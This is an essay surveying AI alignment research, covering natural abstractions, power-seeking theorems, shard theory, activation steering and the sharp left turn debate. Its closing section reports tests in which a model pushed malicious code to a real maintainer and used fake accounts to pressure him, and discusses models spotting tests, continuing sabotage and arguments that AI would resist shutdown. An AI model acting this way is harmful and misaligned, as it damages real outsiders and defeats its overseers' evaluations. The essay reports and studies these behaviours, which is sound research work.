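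Natural latents largely resolve the complaint about infinity. The objection about variables still stands, because Alice and Bob have to agree on X₁ and X₂ before the theorem applies. The objection about representation also stands. Wentworth's 2025 update lists representation among the next bottlenecks, along with the laws that relate high-level variables to one another.

### A proof by machine

The finite theory also had a gap. If a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite number of flips determines it exactly, so the bias fails the redundancy condition. For such cases, Wentworth and Lorell had a looser, "stochastic" definition, which requires only that X₁ adds almost no information about Λ once X₂ is known, and vice versa. They hoped to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, and in August 2025 they thought they had. *(∃ Stochastic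 Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* predicts that the result will be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that an important step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* recounts further failed attempts and includes a guess that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two. AI solved it in August 2026. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) describes about a month of work with language models that ended in a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that for any two finite observables, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most a constant C times that of any stochastic one.

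Lorell's proof gave C = 1771, and contributors have since cut this to 96. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the first constant allows a deterministic error of almost 1.8 bits and the second about 0.1 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2.

This is a good example of AI speeding up alignment theory, and the people involved were plainly delighted. But Lorell thought the proof too ugly to write out in prose, and hopes for a simpler one that shows why the result is true. Theorists in this field want to understand their results, and a proof that nobody can follow doesn't help them do that. One person who worked on extending the result also doubts that it matters much to the natural abstractions programme compared with other open problems.

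### Wentworth's experiments

Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that Wentworth had done no major experiments, although he had announced in 2021 that he would test the hypothesis. In 2022 he ran fairly simple checks on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. He told the reviewers that he runs experiments to find the right answers for himself, not to persuade others.

The image editor was far more ambitious. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to let users change natural latents inside a network that generates images. If these matched human concepts, a user could move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They tried the easiest and hackiest method at each step, expecting to learn something even if it failed. The editor did not work very well and they learned little from it. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth calls the project "a pretty major mistake". He adds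 in a comment that it worked about as well as the digit experiments, which had seemed more successful because he had only been trying to move anything in any natural way. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

None of this is strong evidence against the hypothesis. The editor could have failed because the network had no natural latents, because it stored them in a form that the method missed, or because the method was crude. The experiment could not have refuted the hypothesis, because nobody on the project had a way to tell these explanations apart. Most of the useful evidence comes from people who were not testing natural latents.

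### Do different networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues tested this by giving pictures to vision networks and matching captions to language models, then checking whether items close together in one network were also close together in the other. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

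In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues came closer to testing translation directly. Text models turn a passage into a list of numbers, and different models produce different lists. The team learned to translate one model's lists into another's without using any matched pairs, which would be very hard if the models had no structure in common. However, the models had all learned from human writing.

The kind of training data seems to matter. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained vision networks that differed in size, amount of training and type of image, and compared them with recordings of human brains. All three factors affected the similarity, and the closest matches came from the largest networks trained on everyday, human-centred images. Wentworth would expect larger networks to match better. The effect of image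 type fits his view less well than that of sceptics who think networks converge because people took the photographs and wrote the text. Even networks that predict the activity of a mouse's visual cortex equally well can differ considerably inside.

The reason the concepts converge may not matter for present-day alignment, since developers train AI on human data. It matters more for future systems that learn mostly from their own experience, because their concepts could diverge from ours if shared data explains the convergence.

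*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a more general sceptical case, arguing that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. Its example is a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One agent earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If both agents have to be short programs, the first will probably need the concept "top half" and the second the concept "rim", even though they see the same grid through the same senses.

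Wentworth replied that a lack of convergence between agents with different goals would falsify his hypothesis, provided the agents have fairly general capabilities. He noted that people can't see infrared or radio waves but came to use both concepts as they became more capable. The agents on the grid don't need general capabilities, so they don't refute his hypothesis. But a defender can explain away almost any failure to converge by saying that the agent wasn't general enough. Wentworth also predicts that weaker agents should draw on a discrete set of abstractions rather than a continuous range of blends. Researchers could test that on existing networks if they first agreed on what counts as a blend.

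### Selection theorems

Even a complete theory of natural latents would not show that training produces them. Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively that training should. A natural latent contains the least information that makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information should tend to use it. They would need a selection theorem to prove this, which is a result about what internal structure evolution, training or markets tend to produce.

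In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result of this type for agents that see the full state of their environment and can pursue many different goals, including long ones, with nearly the best possible chance of success. Anyone who watches such an agent choose between goals can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The researcher has the agent press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If it starts to prefer "at most k" when k reaches 30, the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. By repeating this for every state and action, the researcher can recover a model of the whole environment, which becomes more accurate as the goals get longer. The result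 does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, which can succeed without such a model.

The theorem is impressive because it assumes nothing about how the agent works inside. For the same reason, it doesn't help much in finding the agent's concepts. The researcher supplies the list of states, and so has already chosen how to divide up the world. The agent's knowledge of the door might also be spread across thousands of habits, with no single place where an interpretability researcher could read or edit it.

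### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with how a network's possible solutions affect what it learns. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings whose loss, or average error, is within ε of a given solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If a model has one parameter w and its loss is w², the acceptable range of w has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. It is usually much lower in a neural network, where many different settings compute the same thing, so researchers use it to measure how complex a solution really is.

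A Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting by how well it fits the data, favours solutions with a low value of

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples and L is the loss per example. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one's and a coefficient 10 higher. The simple solution wins until about 9,100 examples, and then the complex one takes over. Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms during training, look for similar shifts in real networks.

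Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a small two-layer language model. They estimated the learning coefficient around the model's current settings throughout training, and divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. The stages matched changes in what the model could do. It first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases, and later developed the parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. The coefficient helped show when the model had changed, but the researchers needed other interpretability methods to identify the changes.

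Wentworth thinks singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably necessary for understanding how networks learn, but he says it doesn't explain how they represent the structure of the world. A commenter on his 2025 update thinks even this is too generous, because real training can't weigh every possible setting. It makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, so it can miss a good solution that can't be reached gradually. By the commenter's rough estimate, finding a solution with 1000 parts that are useless until all are in place takes about e^(1000c) steps, where c is a constant that depends on the training method. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, it takes about e^(50c) steps. If c is 0.1, the first case takes about 10⁴³ steps and the second about 150.

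The commenter had not worked this out properly or tested it, but the basic point is sound. It does little to weaken Hoogland's experiment, which measured the coefficient at settings that ordinary training had reached. It is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the Bayesian theory to predict which solutions training will reach, a prediction that a selection theorem for neural networks would have to make.

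## The case for experiments first, and whether their results carry over to stronger AI

Alex Turner proved 281 theorems during his doctorate, but he now thinks the best-known ones mislead people about how trained AI behaves. He switched to experiments at the end of 2022, and is one of the few people who have done serious work on both sides of the dispute.

### The power-seeking theorems

A dead animal can't find food or a mate, so staying alive helps with almost any goal an animal might have. Turner wanted to prove something similar about AI agents. In 2021 he and his colleagues measured the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their definition as

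POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and represents a goal. V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

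Suppose an agent chooses between a left-hand room with two exits and a right-hand room with three. Each exit leads to a different end state, where the agent stays forever, and each end state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The best of two such rewards averages 2/3 and the best of three averages 3/4, and these averages are the powers of the two rooms. If the agent cares mostly about where it ends up, it should choose the right-hand room whenever that room leads to the best of the five end states. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the right-hand room is the better choice for three fifths of goals. If the agent could also choose shutdown, which is like a single end state, shutdown would be the best option for only one goal in six.

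The theorems also cover goals that aren't random. Shuffling any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a range of goals. If one set of options includes a copy of another, at least as many of these goals favour the larger set as the smaller. Turner and his colleagues concluded that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they would also gather resources at the expense of others.

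The result depends heavily on which goals are counted. Turner later showed that the tendency vanishes if goals can depend on every action the agent takes, because each goal that favours survival is then matched by one that favours death. Thorstad instead changes the agent's environment, replacing the shutdown state with a huge network of connected states, called Dreamland, where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same reasoning most goals favour going there. If we reject that conclusion because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then we can learn little about shutdown from the number of states either.

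### Reward, goals and shards

Turner himself objects that the theorems describe the wrong kind of agent, one that gets as much reward as possible. In 2021 he treated reward as the agent's goal, but in training, reward only determines how strongly the tuning procedure reinforces whatever produced an action. If a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that is always in the top right corner, it may just learn to go to that corner. We can't predict which habit it will learn by counting reward functions. Turner wrote in 2024 that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper. The informal argument still holds, because a mouse with a long-term goal would find it useful to stay alive wherever that goal came from.

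Turner blames part of the mistake on vocabulary. Theorists write about "reward", "goals" and "power-seeking" before anyone has shown that those words describe anything in a network. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that a programmer who has named a piece of code "understand" should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. Turner wants alignment researchers to do the same, at least in their heads. His own paper illustrates the problem. It says an agent has "power" if it is well placed to reach its goals, and Thorstad points out that those goals could include saving the whales.

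In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory as an alternative to the idea of an AI with one fixed goal. They think training builds many separate influences on a network's decisions, called shards, which become active in situations like those that formed them. If people learn to care about their friends mostly while seeing them, the theory predicts that they will care more about a friend they can see than one they can't, and they often do. Pope told AXRP, an alignment podcast, that GPT-4's goal is not to minimise its prediction error, although its training minimised that error. On this view an AI wouldn't need perfect values, as long as the shards that make it care about people have enough influence on its decisions.

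Turner also expects networks to pick up decent values from human writing, partly because of natural abstractions. Wentworth, who came up with that idea, thinks this is too hopeful. As Wentworth reads Turner, an AI would have to form the intended concept of, for example, happiness, and its goals would have to settle on that concept rather than on the label "happy" in its training data. Wentworth calls this the easiest version of alignment by default. Another researcher finds Turner's arguments convincing for systems trained like ChatGPT, which mostly imitate people, but not for systems that find and use new knowledge on their own.

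Turner admits that he never set shard theory out as a list of claims that others could attack. He gives three reasons for leaving it for experiments. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He was tired of arguing on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. The researcher Andrew Critch had also persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. Critch advised him to do something other people couldn't, then explain the theory when they asked how. Turner does not give the failure of theory as a reason, and two of his reasons are mainly about arguing online. Still, following Critch's advice is also a sound way to test a theory.

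### Activation steering

Turner's team began with a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained it with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which looked like two competing shards. Turner's team ran the network on a maze with cheese, then on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations while the network ran, the mouse largely ignored the cheese.

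They also found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. Setting one activation in such a channel to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze. The team called this "locally retargeting the search", after the last step of Wentworth's plan. It is a very small version of that step, because a place in a maze is much easier to specify than human values. But the team did change what a network pursued without first settling what a goal is.

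Next they steered GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. To make its output more loving, a researcher runs the model on the word "Love" and records the activations at layer 6, then does the same with "Hate" and subtracts the second set from the first. The resulting list of numbers roughly represents the difference between the two words. The researcher multiplies it by a chosen strength, such as 5, and adds it to the activations at layer 6 while the model reads a new prompt. The later layers then run as usual. The method needs only one pair of words and no further training.

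With this vector, GPT-2-XL took a sentence that began with hatred and continued it affectionately. Another vector, made from the word "wedding", led the model to use wedding-related words in over 90 per cent of its continuations, compared with about 2 per cent without it. After seeing the cheese vector work on a few mazes, Turner had given a 60 per cent chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models.

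Steering turned out to be less useful on stronger models. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained vectors that raised an early Gemini 1.5 model's score on a test of truthfulness by more than 10 per cent. On the next version, well-written prompts did at least as well as the vectors, and the project ended. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on two of Google's open models in a benchmark called AxBench. Prompting scored about 0.9 out of 2 on average, while a method close to Turner's, which subtracts average activations, scored about 0.24. Steering is a poor substitute for instructions when a model follows them well, but it could still help researchers with a model they can't rely on to cooperate.

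Turner next trained models instead of editing them as they ran. A model will often give a worse answer if the user mentions a mistaken belief, or comply with a harmful request if it is wrapped in a story. In consistency training, which Turner and his colleagues tested in 2025, the model learns to respond as it would have without the belief or the story. The training examples are the model's own responses to the plain requests, so nobody has to write new ones. One version trains the model to produce the same words, and the other to have the same internal activations. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first version cut the success rate of one set of disguised harmful requests from 68 per cent to 3 per cent. The second cut it only to 38 per cent, so working on the model's internals was again the weaker method.

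### Benchmarks and frontier models

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a more general case for experiments in *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022). They argue that deep learning systems are too complex for anyone to deduce much about them from first principles, and that machine learning advances mainly when many people test ideas against shared measurements. So they want safety researchers to build good measurements and to choose work that makes models safer without making them more capable in general.

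The main objection, which Wentworth makes to iterative design, is that people in a poorly understood field tend to measure the wrong thing. Hendrycks and his colleagues provided some of the evidence for this in 2024, when they found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company could report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. However, they discovered this by experiment, and it gave them a way to tell better benchmarks from worse ones.

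Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones available. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, and some safety methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers, work only once the model is good enough. Critics object that a company that builds frontier models to study them also speeds up the race it worries about. The argument is also a stronger case for giving researchers access to such models than for having safety-minded people build them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran some of the most informative recent experiments on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it needed access to the models' full written reasoning.

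### The sharp left turn

All of this work is much less useful if results on present models don't hold for stronger ones. Soares predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* that they won't, because of what he calls a sharp left turn. He assumes that some AI will eventually generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master physics or bioengineering without practising every skill, much as people reached the Moon without being selected for rocketry over generations.

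His next premise is that capabilities generalise together. An AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, and those lessons make it better at nearly everything. He then argues that nothing comparable brings its goals closer to those of its designers, since accurate thinking is equally useful for any goal. His last premise is that the new abilities will undo the old training. An AI that had learned to accept shutdown would now understand that shutdown prevents it from getting what it wants, and would start to resist.

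Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and gave them hunger and sexual desire as means to that end. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as a goal, and instead invented condoms. An observer of the apes would have seen behaviour well suited to spreading genes, but learned little about what people would do later.

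For the same reason, Soares expects AI to do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, giving people a false sense of security. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* he compares such tests to making a man mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse real power, when the man knows that the townspeople can still stop him. Soares admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is already in, so people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. He would reconsider if a technical understanding of intelligence contradicted him, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, though he can't name the thresholds in advance.

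Pope replied in 2023 that evolution is no guide to AI training. Evolution mostly shaped the genes that set up a brain, and each brain then did its own learning, nearly all of which was lost when its owner died. People moved ahead of other animals once culture let them keep that learning and build on it. AI developers already keep what their models learn, so there is no similar store of wasted learning that could cause a sudden jump. They also train the network that acts, whereas evolution could influence behaviour only through genes.

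This reply considerably weakens the case for a sudden jump. It does less to weaken the premise about goals, because Soares could be right that accurate thinking serves any goal even if capabilities rise smoothly. Pope responds to that premise by arguing that human values are easy for a network to learn and use in its decisions, so it would become aligned before it became dangerous. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* tries to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing AI that learns under close supervision from AI that learns on its own, and ends up mostly pessimistic. The distinction helps explain why both sides find their own examples convincing. A chatbot gets human feedback on the kind of answers it will go on giving, while an AI doing original science would often face problems its trainers had never seen.

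Turner complains that pessimists exempt their theories from ordinary testing. If conveying human goals to a machine were as hard as they used to suggest, he argues, GPT-4 should have been very hard to turn into a helpful assistant. Soares answers that everyone expected capable AI to understand what people want, and that the open question is whether it will care. One of Turner's critics predicted, more specifically, that training by reward would break down in opaque systems that act independently and understand their own situation, but he didn't expect those systems to be bad chatbots.

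### What happened in AISI's tests

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access. According to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

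Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited its notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 edits it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep.

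They then tested eight models on 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Company | Model, oldest first | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

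An experimenter can point to Anthropic's rows. Testers found a serious failure in a real system, learned a good deal about how it happened, and saw it almost disappear in later models, without first having to define agency. The failure also appeared early enough to study, whereas Soares's mock dictator shows his true character only when it is too late to stop him.

Soares could cite the same experiments. Attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and with each new OpenAI model. The weaker models often held back because they had met practical obstacles, so some of their restraint may have been lack of skill. Mythos 5 could also give the right moral answer and then do the opposite, which is why Soares puts little weight on moral answers. The critic's prediction that trouble would come when models acted independently, not in conversation, also held up well.

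The improvement in later models is also hard to interpret. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which it was. AISI gave a similar warning about an earlier test of whether models would carry on with sabotage already under way, in which Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

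OpenAI's figures may instead overstate how freely GPT-6 Astra would attack on the real internet, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results.

None of these models took a sharp left turn. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked because it pursued its task too hard, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded convenient conclusions. The models' alignment did not carry over from answering questions to long, difficult work, which partly supports Soares's general worry. This is much weaker evidence for his claim that all such alignment training will fail together once AI becomes capable enough.

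Researchers could learn more by making the newer models less suspicious and seeing whether the attacks return. AISI is trying to do this with more realistic simulations, and activation steering is another way. In 2025 Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress activations associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. To rely on this method, researchers would have to know that they had removed the suspicion itself and not just the model's tendency to mention it. They can't yet use Wentworth's theory to find out, though it is meant to help with questions of this kind.
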